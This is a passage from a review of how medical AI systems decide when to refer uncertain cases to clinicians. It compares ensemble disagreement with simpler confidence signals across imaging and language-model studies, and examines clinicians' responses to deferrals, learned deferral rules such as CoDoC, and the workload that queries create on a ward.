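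*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (Khan and Ahmad, 2026) used a larger test set, a fifth of a collection of 25,331 magnified photographs of skin lesions in eight categories. The system tries to separate features of the lesion from distractions such as hairs and ruler marks. Three networks classify the separated features, and another combines their predictions into a total amount of evidence. The system defers the images with the least evidence, so disagreement affects the decision only indirectly.

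| Share deferred | Accuracy on kept images | Melanomas missed | Basal cell cancers missed | Squamous cell cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 95.1% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% |

If we treat these as ordinary accuracies (the 89.7% is an average over the eight categories), the system gets about 103 of 1,000 images wrong. The first 100 deferred images contain about 42 of these errors, and the next 100 contain about 22. A standard ensemble of five networks reached 87.3% without deferral. Khan and Ahmad give no deferral results for it, so the study does not show whether their signal works better than one from a standard ensemble.

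### Disagreement compared with a single model's confidence

Before building an ensemble, developers would want to know whether its disagreement reveals errors that a single network's confidence does not. The usual measure of confidence is the highest probability the network gives to any diagnosis.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared this simple measure with more advanced scores on a wide range of medical images. Where possible, it used the same classifier for every score, so that differences in the results would reflect the scores and not the classifiers. None of the advanced scores consistently outperformed the simple one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared methods from several research fields and found that the simple measure did best overall. A better signal may still exist, but any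 proposed signal based on disagreement should have to perform at least as well as the simple measure.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation. They split an ensemble's total uncertainty into its members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, much as the entropy measures do, and asked whether the disagreement adds anything to the average uncertainty.

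Abe and colleagues tested ensembles on everyday photographs, some from the same source as the training images and some from elsewhere. The members disagreed more about the unfamiliar photographs, as defenders of ensembles would expect. But among photographs with the same average member uncertainty, they disagreed almost equally about familiar and unfamiliar ones. Measuring disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own confidence already indicated about unfamiliarity. Compared with one smaller network, a larger network and an ensemble of four smaller ones also improved predictions on mostly the same photographs. The researchers still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model, since training an equally good single network is not always easy.

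Medical comparisons from 2026 mostly fit this account. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to recognise abnormalities in images of the digestive tract. They tested three signals on 5,909 images with different resolutions from the training images:

| Signal | Area under the accuracy-coverage curve | Accuracy on the most certain quarter |
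|---|---|---|
| One network's confidence | 0.779 | 84.3% |
| Variance between the five networks | 0.778 | 84.7% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.786 | 85.2% |

Disagreement alone was about as good a referral signal as one network's confidence. The five networks were different enough to disagree, with an average pair giving different diagnoses for 21% of the images. The best signal was the entropy of the average prediction, which measures the ensemble's overall confidence. Its lead over the single network on the most certain quarter of images was only about 13 images out of 1,477.

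Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, chose mutual information as their main signal because they wanted to test disagreement, but predictive variance and plain confidence both ranked the errors better. Mutual information is zero when all five ensemble members give a nodule a 50% chance of being malignant, even though the diagnosis is as likely to be wrong as right. The researchers therefore added a separate rule that sends nodules with intermediate probabilities to a radiologist.

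An ensemble can improve how cases are ranked by confidence even when nobody measures its disagreement. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) combined two networks and halved the area under the risk-coverage curve, compared with the better of the two alone. The improvement appeared in all five rounds of testing, although the study detected no significant difference in accuracy. But the combination missed 14 abnormal images, compared with 10 for the single network, so a laboratory that chose by the curve alone would have picked the system that missed more abnormal images.

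The clearest exception is the study of throat tumours by Sahlsten and colleagues, in which the CV was the best signal for referral and expected entropy the worst. The test scans came from 67 patients at another hospital. The quality measure, the Dice coefficient, is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, so 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the area under the quality curve as the researchers removed the most uncertain scans:

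| Signal | Area under the quality curve |
|---|---|
| CV of tumour volume | 0.782 |
| Mutual information | 0.772 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.771 |
| Dice-risk (expected mismatch between outlines) | 0.769 |
| Expected entropy | 0.752 |

Because expected entropy ignores disagreement, its low score suggests that disagreement added useful information here, possibly because a network can confidently draw a sharp outline around the wrong region, and comparing it with other networks reveals the error. However, the differences among the first four signals are small for a sample of 67 patients. The paper is also inconsistent about which signal correlates most strongly with outline quality. It is the CV in the text but predictive entropy in the abstract.

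Estimating a treatment's value is more like predicting a number than choosing a diagnosis. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) tested five-model ensembles that predict a number along with a range for the true answer. On 18 of 20 datasets, rejecting the cases with the widest ranges left smaller errors than rejecting the cases with the most disagreement. On all 20, a rejection rule trained together with the predictor worked better than disagreement.

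A Q-network that predicts quantiles of the outcome could also supply such a range. However, while a wide range suggests a large error in a prediction task, for a treatment it may reflect only aleatoric uncertainty, which the clinician cannot remove. The diagnostic results therefore give developers a reason to compare disagreement with simpler signals, but they do not show that a single Q-network could replace an ensemble.

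### New hospitals and scanners

Most of these tests draw the training and test cases from the same collection, which can inflate the results. In the endoscopy study, the five networks' area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one) was 0.994 with a random split, but 0.723 when they were trained on images of one resolution and tested on images of other resolutions. Resolution may not be the only cause of the drop, because the second experiment had only 837 images for training and validation, and images of different resolutions may also come from different devices or show different diseases.

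Deferral helped, but at a high price. Accuracy on the kept images rose as the system deferred more of them:

| Share deferred | Images kept | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,909 | 68.3% |
| 25% | 4,432 | 72.7% |
| 50% | 2,954 | 77.5% |
| 75% | 1,477 | 85.2% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. As deferral rose from 0% to 75%, specificity (the share of normal images correctly identified) rose from 84.5% to 98.5%, while sensitivity (the share of abnormal images found) rose from 46.1% to only 61.1%. Another passage gives slightly different starting values, but the pattern is the same. These figures imply that about 204 of the 219 errors among the most certain quarter of images were missed abnormalities, which are more dangerous than false alarms. If a hospital let the system clear these patients without review, nearly all its errors would be of this kind.

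Recalibration on images from the new resolutions cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to 4. As in the earlier chest X-ray study, it did not improve how well the networks distinguished abnormal images from normal ones.

In the thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues developed their rule on 5,000 ultrasound images and then applied it unchanged to 614 images from another collection. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and the system sent 83.7% of the new images to a radiologist, compared with 31.1% of the original images. However, the 31.1% came from a more permissive setting, which let the 80% of images with the least disagreement pass the first check. The setting used for the new images was designed to let only 50% pass, so it would have sent about half or more of even the original images to review. Part of the increase is therefore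 due to the stricter setting.

Sending more unfamiliar images to a radiologist is a fairly safe kind of failure, but it removes most of the saving in work. The thresholds were not fully reliable even on the original collection. Sadib and colleagues tuned them so that at most 2% of the nodules the system advised against biopsying would be malignant, but on the test images 14 of 443 such nodules (3.2%) were.

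Sahlsten and colleagues found that fixed thresholds can also fail in the opposite direction. They used data from the original hospitals to set CV thresholds for expected Dice coefficients of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. At the new hospital, the threshold for 0.80 referred none of the 67 patients, although their average Dice coefficient was only 0.716. The threshold for 0.85 referred 14 patients, and the remaining outlines averaged 0.752. The threshold for 0.90 referred everyone. The CV ranking was still useful at the new hospital, but the thresholds no longer matched the expected Dice coefficients.

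### When all the answers agree

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it generates words partly at random. Developers can therefore ask it the question several times and treat the answers much like the votes of an ensemble. However, these answers come from one set of weights, so they have even more in common than answers from separately trained networks.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice medical questions, using small models with 8 billion parameters. The main model answered each question eight times. The table shows how often all eight first answers agreed and how often those unanimous answers were wrong.

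| Set of questions | Unanimous | Wrong when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert level | 29% | 79.0% |

Referring every MedQA question on which the model's eight answers differed would send 41% of the questions to a clinician, and the model would still get 13.4% of the rest wrong. On the expert-level questions, the eight answers matched less often, which is a useful warning, but when they did match, they were usually wrong. A hospital that trusted unanimous answers because they were usually right on routine questions would therefore accept mostly wrong answers on difficult ones.

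Disagreement was still informative on the full set of MedQA questions. The share of first answers that agreed separated right from wrong final answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.677, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's stated confidence had an area of 0.585. When the first answers differed, the system retrieved medical documents, showed the model its earlier answers and asked again, for up to eight rounds or until all the answers agreed. Agreement after the final round had an area of 0.512. Developers who let ensemble members influence one another should therefore record the members' disagreement beforehand.

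Wang and colleagues tried to find errors shared by every answer by searching for evidence against each unanimous answer and asking the model again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong cases and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. On the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, these rates would flag 14 to 27 of the 100 errors, along with 21 to 36 correct answers. Irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong answers, so the content of the evidence mattered. The method, combined with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, could keep 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% for all unanimous questions. Many shared errors would still remain among the questions it kept.

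*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) gave a model that reads both images and text five variants of a query about images of bowel tissue. Agreement between the answers ranked errors better than the average of the model's stated confidences, both on validation images and on images from another group of patients. The most common answer was hardly more accurate than a single answer, so the advantage came from the signal rather than from better diagnoses. This result is compatible with those for ordinary image classifiers, because a language model's stated confidence is a different quantity from a classifier's output probability and seems to be a weaker signal of error.

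A model can also give consistent answers to questions on which physicians disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 models clinical decisions on which physicians were divided, and asked each model ten times per case. For 11 of the 12, the median entropy of the decisions was zero, meaning that the model typically made the same choice all ten times. The physicians' median was 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of about 72% to 28%. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians more. These cases have no agreed right answer, so the study does not count errors, but a rule that refers a case when one model's repeated answers differ would seldom refer them to a clinician.

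### Unequal effects across patients

Some patients may gain little from deferral even when the average result improves. In the dermoscopy study, deferring 20% of the images reduced the rate of missed basal cell cancers by 57% but the rate of missed squamous cell cancers by only 45%. The difference between the two rates fell from 6.8 percentage points to 4.7, but the ratio of the squamous cell rate to the basal cell rate rose from 1.9 to 2.5. Whether deferral made the system fairer to patients with squamous cell cancer therefore depends on whether one compares the rates by difference or by ratio.

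The extra reviews are also spread unevenly across diagnoses. In the endoscopy study, the average entropy was 0.54 for the mildest grade of ulcerative colitis and 0.08 for severe inflammation of the oesophagus, so patients with mild colitis would wait for an expert much more often. This is reasonable if their images are harder to classify, but a hospital with many such patients would need more staff than it would estimate from the average query rate.

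A greater danger is that the members share errors about a group that is rare in the training data. Suppose a skin cancer system is wrong about 8% of patients with light skin and 20% of patients with dark skin. The ensemble disagrees about many of its errors on light skin. On dark skin, all its members extrapolate from the same light-skinned patients and make the same mistakes. The following figures are invented:

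| | Light skin | Dark skin | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors before deferral | 72 (8.0%) | 20 (20.0%) | 92 (9.2%) |
| Patients deferred | 135 | 10 | 145 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Retained error rate | 4.2% | 20.0% | 5.8% |

Referral lowers the overall error rate among the patients the system keeps by more than a third, but patients with dark skin do not benefit, because the system catches their errors no more often than random selection would. Their error rate was 2.5 times that of the other patients before referral and is almost five times as high afterward. Lowering the referral threshold for everyone would mostly add referrals of patients with light skin.

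The dermoscopy study cannot show whether this happens in practice. Khan and Ahmad point out that most of their images show lighter skin, and they did not test darker skin types separately. To find such a gap, researchers would have to report the query rate and the retained error rate for each group, and include enough patients from the smaller groups to measure both.

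## What happens when the case reaches the clinician

Most of the diagnostic tests exclude referred cases from the calculation. In a hospital, a clinician then has to make the decision, usually knowing that the AI declined to make it. Many simulations assume that this knowledge has no effect, and treat the answers clinicians gave without any AI as the answers the same clinicians would give after a deferral. Experiments with people show that this assumption can be wrong.

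### Clinicians who know that the AI deferred

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination. For each case, they decided separately on antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's score for every condition. For the other 134, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the scores likely to mislead them.

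The researchers chose the deferrals using the known diagnoses, not the AI's uncertainty. They hid every wrong prediction and some correct ones, with the correct ones making up about 11% of the hidden predictions. No real uncertainty signal is that accurate, so the experiment shows how clinicians respond to a nearly ideal one. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

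| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Misleading predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Deferral recovered 5 of those points, and the remaining gap to their unaided accuracy was not statistically significant. But with deferral, clinicians left out significantly more needed treatments than they did without AI, about 11 more in every 100. This happened even though everyone in the deferral group had first confirmed that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition.

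Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have made the other conditions come to mind more easily. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because clinicians in the deferral group usually saw some scores next to the message. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also account for part of the rise in both groups.

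Experience with decision support tools may help. Under deferral, the share of needed treatments that clinicians left out rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

These results matter for the threshold because the earlier cost calculation assumed that clinicians correct 80% of the wrong recommendations they receive. In this survey, clinicians were right 55% of the time on decisions where the AI was nearly always wrong. At that rate, the 130 queries in the worked example would leave 67 errors instead of 57.

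An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people, recruited online, whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs because an ensemble's combined score fell in a range where people tend to do better than the AI. Disagreement between the ensemble's members was not used to decide when to defer. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The last two accuracies in the table are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

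| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The deferral notice helped, possibly because people looked harder at photographs they expected to be difficult. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy, even though the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. A wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by 5.1. Participants who didn't see predictions were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI classified correctly, but they did no better than guessing on the others, at 50.5%. People were therefore less sure where the AI was wrong, and they followed it more when they were unsure.

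The experiment also shows how hard referred cases can be. Participants were right about 60% of the time on deferred wildlife photographs, while the volunteers who originally labelled the photographs were individually right about 96% of the time. Deferral does not explain the whole gap, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many of the AI's errors. Still, a simulation that assigns clinicians their average accuracy over all cases will probably overestimate their accuracy on referred ones.

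The two experiments differ in design as well as participants. Bondi and colleagues' system deferred a single yes-or-no question, while the system in Jabbour and colleagues' survey of clinicians hid some scores and showed others. A sepsis system that hid only the disputed vasopressor score and still showed the fluid score would be closer to the survey, and clinicians might overlook the vasopressor. Handing over the whole decision would avoid that risk.

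### Showing the uncertainty instead

A query can also be a request for a second opinion, in which case the clinician still sees the recommendation on the screen. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) studied how people use information about an AI's reliability. They recruited 272 US adults online, without selecting for medical expertise. Each participant made 40 judgements about whether a person's income was above $80,000, and learned after each one whether it was correct. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

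| Help from the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and both also did slightly better than the AI alone. The reliability information helped only when it was right. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors so that four had low stated reliability and four had high. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, both groups followed the AI less often on the low-reliability errors and more often on the high-reliability ones.

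The AI in this experiment was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, and its confidence was the average of the trees' probabilities. When it was confidently wrong, therefore, most of the trees supported the same wrong answer. If a sepsis system displayed agreement among its models as a sign of reliability, clinicians might likewise become more willing to follow an error the models shared.

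Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw on the same 272-person study to recommend that AI systems show physicians their accuracy on similar past cases. They describe this as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original results hardly support this. People shown the accuracy on similar cases followed confident errors more often than people shown only the prediction, and their small advantage over the confidence group was not statistically significant. The recommendation may still be sensible, but physicians have yet to test it.

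Other experiments also suggest that people's accuracy depends on the quality of the signal. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Cabitza reports that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of 184 people solving logic puzzles by 20%. In a skin cancer task described in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants classified 53% of cases correctly on their own, far below the AI. After they saw its predictions, their accuracy rose on every case the AI had right and fell on every case it had wrong. More than half of them had correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI missed, so some must have abandoned a correct answer.

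*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes a test in which medical experts used a language model that explains its uncertainty. With the model's help, the experts became 10.7% better at recognising uncertain cases, but their diagnoses hardly became more accurate, even though the model's disagreement with them was a good sign of error. Before receiving help, the experts were wrong on 38 of 200 cases. The model disagreed with them on 28 of these, but on only 14 of the 162 they had right. The experts were therefore wrong in 67% of the cases where the model disagreed with them, compared with 6% of those where it agreed. A hospital could use such disagreements to decide when a second clinician should look at a case, even though the model's own answer may also be wrong.

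### Asking when the clinician is likely to do better

When an AI is uncertain about a case, a clinician will not necessarily do better. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to learn when clinicians outperform the AI. For each past case it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. The AI itself stays unchanged, so a hospital could add CoDoC to a commercial product.

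These invented figures show how its choices can differ from a rule that asks whenever the AI is unsure:

| AI's score for cancer | AI right | Clinicians right | Ask when unsure | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 70% | 90% | Asks | Asks |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 65% | 60% | Asks | Keeps the case |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 92% | 97% | Keeps the case | Asks |

The real method estimates how clinicians' sensitivity and specificity, rather than their simple accuracy, compare with the AI's at each score. A weight sets the relative importance of sensitivity and specificity. The method also smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores, because only 243 of the 12,169 British cases used to fit it were cancers. Without smoothing, many different thresholds would fit such data equally well, and some would fail on new patients.

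Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and arbitration can settle the result. When CoDoC did not decide a case itself, it sent the case through this same process.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
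| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last setting found about as many cancers as the human readers and cut the clinical workload by 66%. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to 21%. The study classed the setting that found more cancers as no worse in specificity only because it allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points. For every 1,000 women without cancer, that setting would recall about 49, compared with 39 for the human readers.

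CoDoC also improved on clinicians and AI for three of five commercial systems that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's confidence could have produced a significant improvement.

All the human readings came from past records, so no reader was told that an AI had deferred the case. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped build CoDoC, describes the settings as hypothetical. The gains would be smaller if a deferral notice makes readers miss more disease, as it may have done in the survey by Jabbour and colleagues, and larger if it makes them more attentive.

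A later system for staging liver scarring from CT scans also divides the work between the model and radiologists according to what each does better. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Choosing between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

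Developers could give CoDoC an ensemble's disagreement in place of a confidence score. CoDoC would then learn the levels of disagreement at which clinicians do better than the ensemble, and it would not refer high-disagreement cases if clinicians also did badly on them. But developers would still need to know whether the ensemble or the clinician was right in each past case, and treatment records do not show this.

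### Experts who tire, adapt and make predictable errors

CoDoC learns how accurate clinicians are on average, but their accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a diagnosis, and a radiologist is right on 85% of such cases at eight o'clock but on 75% by noon. The system should refer the case to the radiologist at eight but use the model's diagnosis at noon.

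Mou and colleagues train the deferral rule on the time of day or on the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy followed a pattern from a study of tired trainees. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over 14 findings, was 0.837, compared with 0.792 for a rule that ignores the time of day. They exaggerated the change in the radiologist's accuracy over the day to make differences between methods visible, so the gain in a real department would probably be smaller.

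Under this approach, the system makes more decisions alone as the clinician tires, so nobody is likely to catch an error that the ensemble members share. A system that rarely refers cases also can't detect that the clinician has recovered, because it observes the clinician's accuracy only on referred cases.

The choice of which cases to refer can affect the clinician. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three standard deferral methods refer rare classes disproportionately often. On chest X-rays, where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods referred 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. This may be desirable, because radiologists most need to see the rare disease, but it also gives them a misleading impression of how common the disease is.

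To study the effect on people, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 online participants each sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, 62% when 90% were smooth, and 79% when 10% were smooth. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when these were the majority. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mixture and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. In the uneven groups, switching to the other answer was more often wrong after a longer run.

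The mix of cases would be less lopsided among the chest X-ray referrals than among these galaxies. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test images as in the training data, they would make up 12% to 16% of the referred images, so most referrals would still be negative. Radiologists also have more experience with their task than the participants had with galaxies. The galaxy study is a reason to tell clinicians how referral changes the mix of cases, but it does not show how much their accuracy would fall.

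Some human errors are regular enough to correct. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) propose that a system learn to adjust each expert's answers. Imagine a clinician who consistently overestimates hospital stays by about two days. The clinician's average squared error is 4.5, of which 4 comes from this habit. If the system's own average squared error is 3, asking the clinician looks pointless. Once the system learns to subtract two days, the clinician's error falls to 0.5, and asking is worthwhile unless it costs too much.

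A system can learn the correction only by consulting experts, but early results can make it consult them less. Montreuil and colleagues' method allows for this by judging experts favourably while the correction is still uncertain. On four test streams, it had lower total costs than seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged. It assumes that the true outcome becomes known every time and that consulting an expert does not alter it. Both assumptions can hold for a forecast, but they fail for a treatment decision because the clinician's answer changes what happens to the patient.

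### Queries on a busy ward

The workload from queries depends on how often the system makes a decision, as well as on the query rate. The table is for an invented unit with 20 patients, where a clinician needs five minutes to answer a query. It uses the query rates that Qin and colleagues reported for simulated patients and for cancer data, rounded to 13% and 40%.

| Decisions per patient | Query rate | Queries per day | Average interval | Clinician time per day |
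|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four hours | 13% | 16 | 92 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| Every four hours | 40% | 48 | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Every hour | 13% | 62 | 23 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| Every hour | 40% | 192 | 7.5 minutes | 16 hours |

If 40% of hourly decisions were referred, answering the queries would occupy one clinician for two-thirds of every 24 hours. The same rate might be acceptable in a cancer clinic, where a treatment decision comes up every few weeks and a specialist would review it anyway.

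Many of these interruptions would also be unnecessary, since 90 of the 130 queries in the worked example concerned recommendations that were already correct. Clinicians often dismiss drug-interaction warnings when most turn out to be irrelevant, and they could come to treat queries the same way. If they hurried and corrected only 40% of wrong recommendations instead of 80%, a query would be worthwhile only when the chance of an error was above 20%, up from 11%, even if it took none of their time. Lowering the threshold to catch more errors can therefore make each query less useful.

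Queries probably won't arrive at a steady pace either. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' data, uncertainty rose as patients approached death, so a deteriorating patient could trigger a query every hour, just when the staff are busiest. Several patients on the same ward may also start triggering queries at the same time, for example during an outbreak or after a change in laboratory equipment. With 20 patients and a 13% query rate, the system would send an average of 2.6 queries per round of decisions. If queries were independent across patients, the standard deviation would be 1.5. A correlation of only 0.1 between patients would raise the standard deviation to 2.6, making rounds with six or more queries much more common.

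Developers could use the query times in their existing simulations to check for such bursts. They could also stop a system from repeating a question about the same patient until the patient's condition changes.

### Referral in use

Breast screening has gone furthest in testing AI referral on real patients. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a prospective study in which an AI estimated the risk in each mammogram and radiologists read only those it did not class as low risk, about a third of the exams. The cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly 15%, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. If the AI wrongly classes a cancer as low risk, no radiologist sees the exam, and the cancer may be found only when symptoms appear or at the next screening.

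Vara's screening software classifies exams when it has high confidence that they are normal or suspicious, and refers the harder ones to radiologists. The company evaluated this approach on 24,501 past exams. Vara and the University of Lübeck have also completed a separate prospective study of about half a million women.

In a third arrangement, the AI adds to the human work instead of replacing part of it. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how hospitals added a commercial system to the usual two readers to flag cases. The clinicians have already given their opinion, so a flag cannot lead them to skip an exam, although it does create more work.

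These programmes show that hospitals can organise referral by AI on a large scale. They refer cases based on estimated risk, confidence or an AI's second reading, so they do not test whether disagreement between ensemble members is a good trigger for referral. Their readers also make one decision per woman every few years, with a biopsy to settle doubtful cases, while a sepsis team decides every few hours.

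The evidence on treatment decisions comes only from simulations and past records, in the work of Qin and colleagues as well as the studies of the sepsis, ventilator and heart failure systems. No clinician in these studies reconsidered a living patient's treatment because an ensemble disagreed.
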